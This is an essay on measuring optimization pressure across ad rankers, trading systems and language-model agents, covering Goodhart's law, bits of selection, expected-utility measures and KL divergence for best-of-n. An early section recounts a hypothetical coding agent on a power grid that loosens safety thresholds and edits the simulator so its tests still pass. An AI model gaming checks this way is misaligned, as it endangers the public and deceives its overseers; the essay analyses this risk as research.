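# Can the optimization pressure of ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents be measured on one scale?

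## What is being compared, and what a common scale would have to do

AI safety researchers use "optimization" broadly, to mean any process that pushes outcomes towards a high score on some measure. Breeding wheat and training a neural network are both examples. Optimization pressure is how strongly the process pushes. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this quantity. In these arguments, a system pursues a goal that its makers got slightly wrong, and the damage grows from little to great as the system pursues the goal harder. This reasoning relies on there being a danger threshold, a point on some scale where the pursuit is strong enough to do great damage, and on one system being able to be nearer to that point than another.

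Three kinds of software now in wide use provide a test of that assumption. Ad rankers decide which advertisements a person sees. Trading systems buy and sell on financial markets. Language-model agents use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out tasks by running commands, searching the web and editing files. All three push hard on a score, but it is far from obvious that "hard" means the same thing in each case.

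### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these systems optimizes a measurable score, the proxy, rather than directly optimizing what people want from it, the true objective. An ad ranker works on predicted clicks or purchases, while the advertiser wants profitable customers. A coding agent's training may have rewarded code that passed some tests, while the project's owner wants code that works. Goodhart's law describes the trouble that optimizing a proxy can cause. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

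*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that share the name. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the true objective plus noise, so picking the top score selects partly for luck, and the true value is lower than the score. In the extremal variant, selection reaches unfamiliar cases where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and objective, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own goals. The standard example is the (perhaps legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

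These variants differ considerably in how worrying they are. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that regressional Goodhart alone hardly deserves the name, because seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than those who are six foot three, and height is no worse a measure at the top of the range. That seems right for the bell-shaped noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where more selection on the proxy still yields more of the true objective, though less than expected. A catastrophe requires one of the other variants, or noise in which extreme values are much more common.

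### Why the argument needs an amount

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and illustrate it with an imaginary coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. An agent acting at random would be fairly harmless, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. A very capable agent finds that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a threshold. It loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

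Their model also gives the amount a symbol. A constrained agent picks the behaviour $P$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is a mixture of the best policies open to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about the true objective, and the second term, the KL divergence, measures how far $P$ has moved away from it. Marklund and his co-authors read $\lambda$ as optimization pressure. At zero the agent stays at $P_0$, useless and benign. With no constraint at all it does whatever the proxy rewards most, which under their assumptions ends in catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. In between, they prove under a mild condition, there is always some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ that beat $P_0$, however little information the designer can convey.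 They call this Goldilocks' Law.

$\lambda$ can adjust the optimization pressure of one agent, but it can't serve as a common scale because its value depends on the units of the proxy it multiplies. Someone who switches from counting reward in dollars to counting it in cents has to divide $\lambda$ by a hundred to describe the same behaviour. A $\lambda$ of 5 for an ad ranker therefore can't be compared with a $\lambda$ of 5 for a trading system.

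*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. It builds on recent theorems about what happens to the true objective when one keeps only the highest proxy scores. The result depends mainly on how common enormous proxy errors are relative to enormous successes on the true objective. If the errors are rarer, more pressure keeps helping (the benign regime). As they become relatively more common, more pressure first stops helping (weak Goodhart) and then makes the true objective worse (strong Goodhart). Because nobody can write down the true objective, nobody can measure these extremes or predict when more pressure will stop helping or start doing harm.

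The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and going from them to "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI is a judgement call. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, stating that Goodhart mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimization does not always lower performance on the target. Both positions still require some measure of optimization. A limit on optimization has to be set in some unit, and checking whether stronger optimization did harm in a given case requires some way to tell that it was stronger.

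### What the three systems do

Each time somebody opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta's ad ranker fills a slot by choosing only among ads that advertisers supply. According to Meta's 2024 description, a first stage cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and larger models then predict the value of each to the person and to the advertiser. Meta's *Bidding overview* lists the advertiser's bid, the bidding strategy and the probability of the result the advertiser asked for as inputs to the score. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the quality of the ad also counts, and the auction runs billions of times a day.

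A trading system chooses what to buy or sell, how much, at what price and when. It can also choose not to trade. Some systems send many orders a second, and others adjust their holdings a few times a month. The score is profit after costs, usually with a deduction for risk. This proxy is unusually close to the owner's true objective, at least once the profit is realized. Profit on past prices, which researchers use to choose strategies, is a much poorer proxy for next year's profit.

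*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes language-model agents as calling tools, retrieving evidence, using verifiers and completing tasks through search and many turns of interaction. At each step an agent chooses a piece of text, such as a sentence, a database query or a command that deletes a directory, from more options than anyone could list. A single task can take a great many steps. The score is harder to identify than in the other systems. During training it may be the number of tests passed, a grader's mark or a rating from a model of human preferences, but a deployed agent often has no score at all.

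### Where the pressure comes in

Optimization pressure is most visible in individual decisions. An ad ranker chooses the ad with the highest predicted value, a trading system chooses the order with the best expected return, and a language-model agent may draft several solutions and keep the one that passes a check.

Optimization also happens earlier, during training. Maier and colleagues describe training as a process that concentrates probability on models with high proxy scores. This fits every case here, but the proxies differ. Engineers commonly train an ad-ranking model to predict clicks accurately, so training optimizes for accuracy, and optimization for clicks begins only when the system sorts ads by the prediction. The same goes for a trading model that forecasts prices. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, optimizes an agent directly for the grader's score. Feedback can also make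 decisions and training harder to separate, because a recommender's suggestions change what users do, and their behaviour becomes the next batch of training data.

The company also adds optimization pressure by keeping the versions with better numbers. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, a talk by two Meta engineers (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025), illustrates ad experiments with an even split of traffic between two versions, one converting 5% of the time and the other 10%. The company can keep the second version without understanding why it won. Trading firms move capital towards strategies that made money, and AI developers release the model that did better on their evaluations. This slow outer loop is easy to forget because no single computer runs it, and it can optimize for a proxy that no engineer wrote into the system. It is also speeding up. Meta (2026) reported that an AI agent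 now generates hypotheses for its ad-ranking models, launches the training jobs and iterates on the results, with people overseeing the key strategic decisions. An agent therefore supplies part of the pressure on an ad ranker, and anyone who measures the two separately has to decide which one to attribute that pressure to.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one; only the final output matters. An example is a search algorithm that tests thousands of designs on a computer. A control process gets a single path. A heat-seeking missile steers as it flies, cannot go back, and gets no feedback on the other trajectories it could have taken. A thermostat is also a controller, and it does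 no searching. A chess program combines selection and control. It has only one game to play, and every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many alternatives.

The distinction matters for measurement because an observer has to assume more to measure control than to measure selection. With selection, the observer can count the candidates and compare the winner with one drawn at random. With control, as Demski points out, the alternatives never happened, and it is unclear what the system would have done without optimizing.

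An ad ranker filling one slot is close to pure selection, except that it compares predictions and learns the actual result only for the ad it shows. Over a month it looks more like a controller. If it uses some impressions to learn how a new ad performs, it faces a bandit problem, which Demski classes as control because every trial has real consequences. A trading system is a controller in the market, where its own orders move prices and no trade can be undone for free, but the research that produced it was selection, often among many strategies tested on the same historical data. A language-model agent resembles the chess program in that it steers through a task one action at a time and may search among drafts within a step, but it has no rulebook listing its legal moves.

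Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. If so, that helps a little here, because an analyst could seek the selection-style figure even for a controller, provided they state the baseline they invented.

### Bits, nats and four tests

A common scale must first have the same unit everywhere. Clicks, dollars and grader's marks can't be converted into one another, but probabilities can be compared directly, usually through their logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An event with probability $p$ has $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so heads on a fair coin has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A six on a fair die, with probability 1/6, has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, while "five or better", with probability 1/3, has only 1.58. When independent events combine, their probabilities multiply and their bits add. Ten heads in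 a row therefore have probability 1/1,024 and 10 bits, and a head together with a six has 3.58 bits. With natural logarithms (base $e$, about 2.718), the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the six has about 1.79 nats.

Bits of selection measure optimization as the base-2 logarithm of one over the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the system did. Information was a vague notion until Claude Shannon showed that bits could quantify it in any context, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the hope that optimization might be quantified in the same way.

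However, measures that share a unit can measure different things. Qin and Zhang also rate agentic systems in bits, but they count the bits still needed, with the system's help, to reconstruct a target such as a chess move or a protein sequence, so a lower figure is better. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent that could bring about any one of $N$ equally likely states has $\log_2 N$ bits of control, whether or not it uses them. Marklund and colleagues count the bits of information that a proxy carries about the true objective. These are all valid uses of the bit, but it would be a mistake to compare figures from any two of them directly.

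The second test is a comparable baseline. An outcome is improbable only relative to some baseline, which for a ranker could be a random eligible ad or last year's ranker, and for a trading system could be random orders or holding the market index. This choice can affect the score more than anything else. Suppose the baseline for a language model is random typing on 26 keys. Any particular ten-letter word then scores 47 bits, even if producing it takes no skill. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the right default distribution is more or less the whole problem, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same person would score very differently in the two places. Comparing systems might not require the one right default, only baselines of the same kind, such as each system's own behaviour before the stage of optimization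 being measured.

A scale should also give the same reading when only the description of the options changes. Suppose a ranker picks the best of 1,000 ads. Measured against a random draw from the list, that is about 10 bits. If the winning advertiser then uploads 999 identical copies, just over half the list is the best ad, and the figure drops to 1 bit, although the same person sees the same picture. If other advertisers had instead added 999,000 worse ads to the original list, the figure would have risen to 20 bits. Ad inventories do grow in this way, now that advertisers generate variants with AI. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* sets a sensible minimum requirement for its own measure: report how outcomes are grouped, and keep the grouping fixed across systems. That is feasible for ads, but it is much less clear what the grouping should be for trading systems and agents,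 whose options nobody can list.

Last, the reading has to bear some relation to harm. The weaker requirement is that, with the proxy and setting fixed, a higher reading goes with a wider gap between the proxy and the true objective. The threshold argument depends on a stronger one, that the same reading means similar danger in different systems. The three regimes of Maier and colleagues cast doubt on that, because ten bits of pressure could help with one proxy and hurt with another. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap as a property of the evaluator and the pressure as how aggressively a system searches against it, which suggests at least two numbers where the catastrophe argument has one. Neither number measures what the system's options can do. A ranker under enormous pressure still only shows someone an ad, while the coding agent on the grid can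 reach the safety thresholds.

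## Counting optimization in bits of selection

Counting optimization in bits goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed measuring how small a target a process hits among all possible outcomes. The calculation requires a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best and a baseline probability for each, but no information about how the process works. Much of the measure's appeal, and most of the complaints about it, come from leaving out that information.

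### From a ranking to a number

Start by ranking the possible outcomes by how well they meet the goal. Then add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the sum. In symbols, an outcome $x$ scores

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y),$$

where $p$ is the baseline and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a process that achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the sum is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 bit and the worst 0.

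Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate this exactly for most real problems, but offered it as a standard that cruder methods could approximate. It has some odd features even in toy cases, and they carry over to any approximation.

One is that luck scores points. Someone who picks one of the eight outcomes blindfolded gets 1.09 bits on average. With a continuous range of outcomes the figure is 1.44 bits, or exactly 1 nat. A blind draw is equally likely to land in any percentile of the ranking, so the probability $q$ of doing at least as well is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score in nats is

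$$\int_0^1 -\ln q \; dq = 1.$$

Half of all blind draws score more than 1 bit, and one in 1,024 scores more than 10. A score of 1.5 bits from a single decision is therefore about what we would expect without optimization. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that even a high score can be evidence against optimization. If every plausible optimizer would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work.

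The ranking also has to come before the result. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if an observer decides afterwards that this sequence was the goal. To prevent this, Yudkowsky credits a process with a goal only when mentioning the goal makes the whole description of events shorter. An ad ranker's score settles the ranking in advance. If a deployed language-model agent has no score, somebody has to supply the ranking and could easily choose one that fits what the agent did.

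Grouping outcomes can also change the score, and duplicate ads are only the simplest case. If the observer stops distinguishing the best of the eight outcomes from the second-best, reaching the top scores 2 bits instead of 3. Merging the six worst into a single "failure" leaves the scores of the top two unchanged as long as the failure keeps its probability of 6/8. But an observer who counts options would give each of the three remaining options equal probability, which lowers the second-best's score from 2 bits to 0.58. A continuous range has no separate options to count, so the score depends on how the baseline spreads probability over the range. Suppose a trading system can order between 1 and 10,000 shares, and the best results come from orders of 5,000 or more. If the baseline spreads probability evenly over the number of shares, such an order scores 1 bit. If it spreads probability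 evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000, the same order scores 3.7 bits.

### A baseline without the optimizer

Yudkowsky describes the baseline as the probabilities that would hold without optimization. The score then measures how surprising the outcome would be to an observer who believed there was no optimizer.

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was suspicious of this because somebody who has studied an optimizer closely can predict its result, so learning about an optimizer seems to make its output less optimized. A programmer who wrote a search algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to say that it doesn't optimize. Alex Altair, a researcher who works on the theory of optimization, replied that the observer only has to suppose that there is no optimizer, without believing it. Knowing about the optimizer removes the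 observer's actual surprise at the result but doesn't change the surprise calculated under that supposition. He compared the score to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

Altair's reply seems right, provided that the observer can work out what to expect without the optimizer. Abram Demski doubts that this is possible in general. His example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns. To score the friend's driving, you might use a car that turns at random at every junction as the baseline. But you actually believe that the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because you know the driver is trying to get there. To build the baseline, you have to forget the driver's purpose while keeping everything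 else you know about the car and the streets. That requires first deciding which part of the world is the agent, and Demski suspects that any general recipe for doing so would have to contain a method for detecting agents. He concludes that the measure works better as a check on agents you have already identified than as a way of finding them.

Deployed systems such as ad rankers and trading funds are easy to find, so the second half of Demski's point matters less for them than the first. Forgetting them is still awkward. Without a large fund in the market, the prices it traded at would have been different. Without the ad ranker, the list of ads would remain, but advertisers wrote those ads and set their bids with the ranker in mind.

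*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests putting a reference agent in the same environment and using its results as the baseline, which avoids having to imagine a world free of optimization. The reference can be an agent that does nothing. But a trading system that does nothing holds cash and makes exactly zero profit. Any profit then has a baseline probability of zero, so a fund that earned one cent would score infinitely many bits. A usable reference agent must therefore have some chance of matching whatever the measured system achieves.

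The reference agent can also be a good one, which lowers the score. Yudkowsky noticed that people do this without meaning to. They give no credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it, because they compare it with their own first idea rather than with random noise. He thought this was why many people saw no progress in AI at the time. Two observers with the same ranking and the same facts can therefore disagree by any number of bits without either making a mistake.

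### When bits add

When decisions are independent under the baseline, their probabilities multiply, so their bits add. A process that hits a one-in-four target and then a one-in-eight target scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

This holds only if "at least this well" means at least this well on each decision separately. Often the owner cares about a total, so a good result on one decision can make up for a bad one elsewhere. If two dice both land on five, scoring them separately gives 1.585 bits each, or 3.17 bits together. But if only the total of 10 counts, a four and a six would have been just as good. Six of the 36 possible rolls reach 10 or more, so the score is 2.585 bits.

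The gap becomes very large with many decisions. Suppose a forecaster predicts on each of 100 days whether a price will rise or fall, and is right on 60 of them. Against a coin-toss baseline, each correct call scores 1 bit and each wrong call scores 0, for a total of 60 bits. Guessing would have earned about 50. If we instead score the number of correct calls, the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is 2.8%, which gives 5.1 bits. Both scores follow the definition, but the 60 bits measure how unlikely a guesser would be to get those particular 60 days right, which doesn't matter to investors.

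Repetition inflates the sum as well. A robot that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, only one of them solved, scores 3 bits. If the puzzle is scrambled and the robot solves it again, its total rises to 6 bits, although it is no better at puzzles. Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The programmers optimized once, when they built it, while the machine has to optimize afresh in every game. Dividing the sum by the number of decisions gives an average that describes how strong the system is rather than how much it has done.

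### Small targets and hard ones

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in 2008 that a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. If the options form a smooth slope up to the best one, a very simple program can climb it, however vast the space. Legg pointed out that simple algorithms on modest hardware would therefore get massive scores, even though nobody would call them powerful minds. A larger target can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a misleading structure.

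An easy task can score more bits than a much harder one. Suppose the task is to produce ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits against a baseline of random digits, even though one line of code can do it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because far more strings qualify.

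A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, compared subtraction with the famously hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Someone can choose a problem of each kind so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving them then scores the same number of bits. By that standard, a desk calculator is as powerful as a machine that could solve any such formula.

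Yudkowsky replied that this sort of complaint concerns effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Effort depends on who is searching. Natural selection works through small changes to DNA, while an engineer with the same design problem has quite different neighbouring options. A search that stalls for one can therefore succeed immediately for the other, even though the target is the same size for both.

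Another commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a measure that doesn't penalize resource use gives a perfect score to exhaustive search, which simply tries every option. Armstrong replied that the result already reflects the effect of limited resources. If somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search that never finishes, it scores zero. The critic largely accepted this but noted that the limits then have to appear somewhere, since ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search get different scores. Armstrong held that the score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

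That is a reasonable position for anyone measuring deployed systems, since a deployed system includes its hardware. The logarithm also means that brute force raises the score less than the critic feared. Suppose a machine tests a billion random candidates a second and keeps the best. It will typically reach about 40 bits after ten minutes and about 59 after ten years, by which time it will have done more than 500,000 times as much work.

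Benchmarks for optimization algorithms take the opposite approach. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) fix the quality an algorithm has to reach and count how many evaluations of candidates it needs to reach it. They argue that this is the only available measure with a generic, meaningful and quantitative interpretation. That is probably true for their purpose, because all the algorithms they compare face the same test problems, but an ad ranker and a trading system have no test problem in common.

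A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished power from effort. Power is a mind's effect on the world as seen from outside, regardless of how the mind works. Effort depends on the search method and the resources each step uses. The commenter added that "optimization pressure" usually refers to effort. Bits of selection measure power, so reading them as pressure assumes that strong results come from great effort. Legg's smooth slope is a counterexample to that assumption.

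Power in this sense also includes advantages unrelated to intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals. A foolish king would outscore a brilliant peasant on this measure. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits in one domain are not intelligence. Counting these advantages may even help in judging danger, since a mediocre trading program with a billion dollars can do more harm than an excellent one with a thousand.

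David Manheim, co-author of the Goodhart taxonomy, accepts the definition in theory but doubts that it can compare different kinds of optimization. Training narrows the range of weights a neural network is likely to have, and that narrowing can be measured in bits. Those bits aren't comparable with bits counted over a ranking of outcomes, because weights can change a great deal without changing what the network achieves. He also worries that an optimizer searching one small region in fine detail may miss a far better region that a coarse search would find, and he did not know how to express that the coarse search is more powerful. A common baseline seems to help with this second problem, though not with the first. If both searches are scored against the same probabilities over the same outcomes, the one that reaches the higher-ranked outcome gets the higher score, however fine or coarse the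 search.

### Ranking alone ignores how much better

Armstrong objected that an AI might reach a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. A commenter replied that the small gain would be due to the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another hundred bits of selection can't add much, however able the optimizer.

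The objection is stronger when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a choice has three possible payoffs, $0, $3 and $4, equally likely under the baseline. A process that guarantees $3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A process that gets $4 half of the time and nothing otherwise scores 1.58 bits when it gets the $4 and 0 bits when it doesn't, an average of 0.79. So the gamble counts as more optimized, although its average payoff is $2, which is less than both the guaranteed $3 and the baseline average of $2.33.

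A ranking puts $4 above $3 and $3 above nothing, but doesn't show by how much. Including the amounts requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The zero point and unit of such a function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to build amounts into Yudkowsky's formula by measuring all utilities from the worst outcome. The score then depends on which outcome is the worst on the list, so adding a catastrophe changes it, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the score comes to Yudkowsky's original, which ignores amounts. The paper also examined a proposal by John Wentworth that turns utilities into code lengths, and found that doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits.

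### Six requirements that give back expected utility

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, posted in August 2023, stopped testing formulas one by one and asked what any good formula would have to satisfy. The measure takes in the baseline $p$, the distribution of outcomes $p_a$ that follows an action, and the utility function $u$. The six formal requirements are:

1. Small changes in any of the inputs change the score only slightly.
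2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities also leaves it unchanged.
4. If expected utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is zero.
5. Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.

Each of them sounds harmless, but together they leave very little room. By the sixth, the score of an action must be the average of some score attached to the individual outcomes. By the fifth, those outcome scores must order all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two sets of numbers which order all gambles in the same way differ only in their unit and zero point. The outcome scores are therefore the utilities again, rescaled and shifted. The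 fourth requirement fixes the shift, which leaves

$$\mathrm{OP} = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive factor that may depend on $p$ and $u$ and that cancels out the unit of utility. One could, for example, divide the gain by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the three-payoff example, the sure $3 would then score (3 − 2.33)/4, or about 0.17, and the gamble would score −0.08. The order is now sensible, but the number is just the average gain on a new scale, and anyone who wanted a theory of optimization comparable to Shannon's theory of information has learned nothing that expected utility didn't already tell them.

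This is also a poor basis for comparing systems. The requirements ensure that switching from dollars to cents makes no difference, but how large a gain in clicks equals a given gain in profit depends on the choice of $c$. Under the best-to-worst rule for $c$, a single extreme outcome that never happens can lower one system's score without changing another's.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, the other author of the Goodhart taxonomy, suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His proposal starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes, whether for good or ill. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would have been enough to do as well:

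$$\min_{p'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u].$$

KL divergence is the measure of disturbance here, though other measures would work. An action that causes a large disturbance for a small gain is credited only with the small disturbance that would have been enough to produce that gain.

The sure $3 changes the baseline drastically, because it makes two of the three payoffs impossible. Probabilities of 1/6 for nothing, 1/3 for $3 and 1/2 for $4 also average $3, and no distribution closer to the baseline averages as much. The sure $3 therefore scores only that distribution's divergence from the baseline, which is 0.14 bits, compared with 0.58 on Yudkowsky's measure. When expected utility falls, the score is minus the size of the smallest change needed to raise it back to the baseline's level, which gives the gamble about −0.02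 bits.

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements and has a recognizable unit. But it no longer gives a score to a single outcome, only to a whole distribution, so an observer who sees one result and knows the baseline can't calculate one. The score also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the version above, a guarantee of $4 scores infinity, because it rules out payoffs that the baseline allows. With $p$ and $p'$ swapped, it would score 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

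The 2023 "impossibility" result shows only that a measure with all six properties is expected utility on some scale, and its discoverers left open that a cleverly chosen $c$ might turn out to be interesting. Yudkowsky's measure escapes the result because it lacks the first, fourth and fifth properties. That is a defect if the aim is to reward useful results, but the aim is open to dispute. One commenter asked why a successful armed robbery should count as less optimization than a menial job that pays more. The robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that one might want to credit only optimization that does the agent some good. For someone worried about catastrophe, difficulty may be more relevant, since an agent that can bring about unlikely outcomes is a concern whether or not it benefits from them.

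None of the six requirements mentions a series of decisions. The sequel calls such series the most promising direction for further work, and suggests requiring that the scores of independent steps be additive, as Shannon required of information.

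## KL divergence and best-of-n equivalents

Researchers who train language models usually measure optimization by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of bits of selection. KL divergence compares a whole policy with the base policy, so it can be calculated without ranking outcomes. The KL divergences of independent decisions also sum to the total, a property that is not among the six requirements. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization applied to a proxy.

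For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, the definition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where the average runs over the answers $y$ that $\pi$ gives. Suppose a model answers some question with "yes" half of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. "Yes" has become 1.8 times as likely and "no" one-fifth as likely, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). If training had made the model always say "yes", the figure would have been ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. A policy identical to the base policy scores 0, and no policy scores less.

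As with Garrabrant's measure, the direction of the divergence matters. Averaging over the base policy's answers instead gives 0.51 nats for the same change. Which answer is better doesn't affect the calculation, so a model that moved to 90% "no" would also score 0.37 nats.

### Deriving the best-of-n formula

In best-of-n, the base policy produces $n$ independent candidates, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. To find the KL divergence, describe each candidate by its percentile $u$, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. A single candidate is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The winner lands at or below $u$ only if all $n$ candidates do, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's density is the derivative of that, $nu^{n-1}$. Since the base density is 1, this is also the ratio inside the logarithm, and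 the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\big[\ln n + (n-1)\ln u\big]\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner.

For 64 candidates, the formula gives 3.17 nats. The calculation uses only the candidates' ranks, not the distribution of their scores, so the formula is the same for clicks, dollars and a grader's marks. That makes best-of-n attractive as a common unit.

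Inverting the formula converts a policy's KL divergence into a best-of-n equivalent. For large $n$ the divergence is close to $\ln n - 1$, so a policy $K$ nats from its base has the same divergence as best-of-n with about $e^{K+1}$ candidates. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence, and each additional nat multiplies that number by about 2.7.

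### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers have treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound and gave an example in which it is far too high. A model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all $n$ candidates are bad, which has probability $1/2^n$. Even with unlimited candidates, the policy only moves from 50% good answers to 100%, so its KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000, and the gap grows without limit as $n$ increases.

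The error comes from treating every percentile as a different answer. An answer with probability 1/2 occupies half of the percentile range. Best-of-n shifts probability towards the top of that half, and the formula counts the shift even though the answer is the same. The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no two answers have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the proof to a wider class of rewards using the data processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly uses the formula as a bound when it relates best-of-n to reinforcement learning.

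For long free-form text, the formula's error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats too high. With 64 candidates and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where a model keeps giving the same few answers, they found that the formula was loose by the time there were about 20 candidates.

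Short menus have the same problem. If a menu has $L$ equally likely options, the KL divergence levels off once $n$ is around $L$, and it can't exceed $\ln L$. A ranker choosing from ten equally likely ads can therefore move at most 2.3 nats from a random choice, however far the winner outscores the rest.

The true KL divergence can also rise in steps. In one of the paper's examples, there are five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence settles near 1.4 nats after a few dozen candidates, because by then best-of-n almost always finds the best of the four common answers. It climbs again as $n$ approaches 10,000 and the rare answer starts to appear, eventually levelling off near 9.2 nats. If the rare answer is an exploit, a long flat stretch in the KL divergence is not evidence that further search is safe.

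### Three counts for best-of-64

People often describe best-of-64 as "6 bits of optimization", since $\log_2 64 = 6$. Its KL divergence is 4.6 bits, and its expected bits of selection are 6.8. All three figures are correct, assuming no ties, but they measure different things.

| Candidates | $\log_2 n$ | KL divergence (bits) | Expected bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
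| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

A policy that always returns an answer from the top 1/64 of the base policy's distribution, without favouring any of those answers over the others, scores six bits. Best-of-64 sometimes returns an answer from outside the top 1/64, because all 64 candidates miss it with probability $(63/64)^{64}$, or about 36%.

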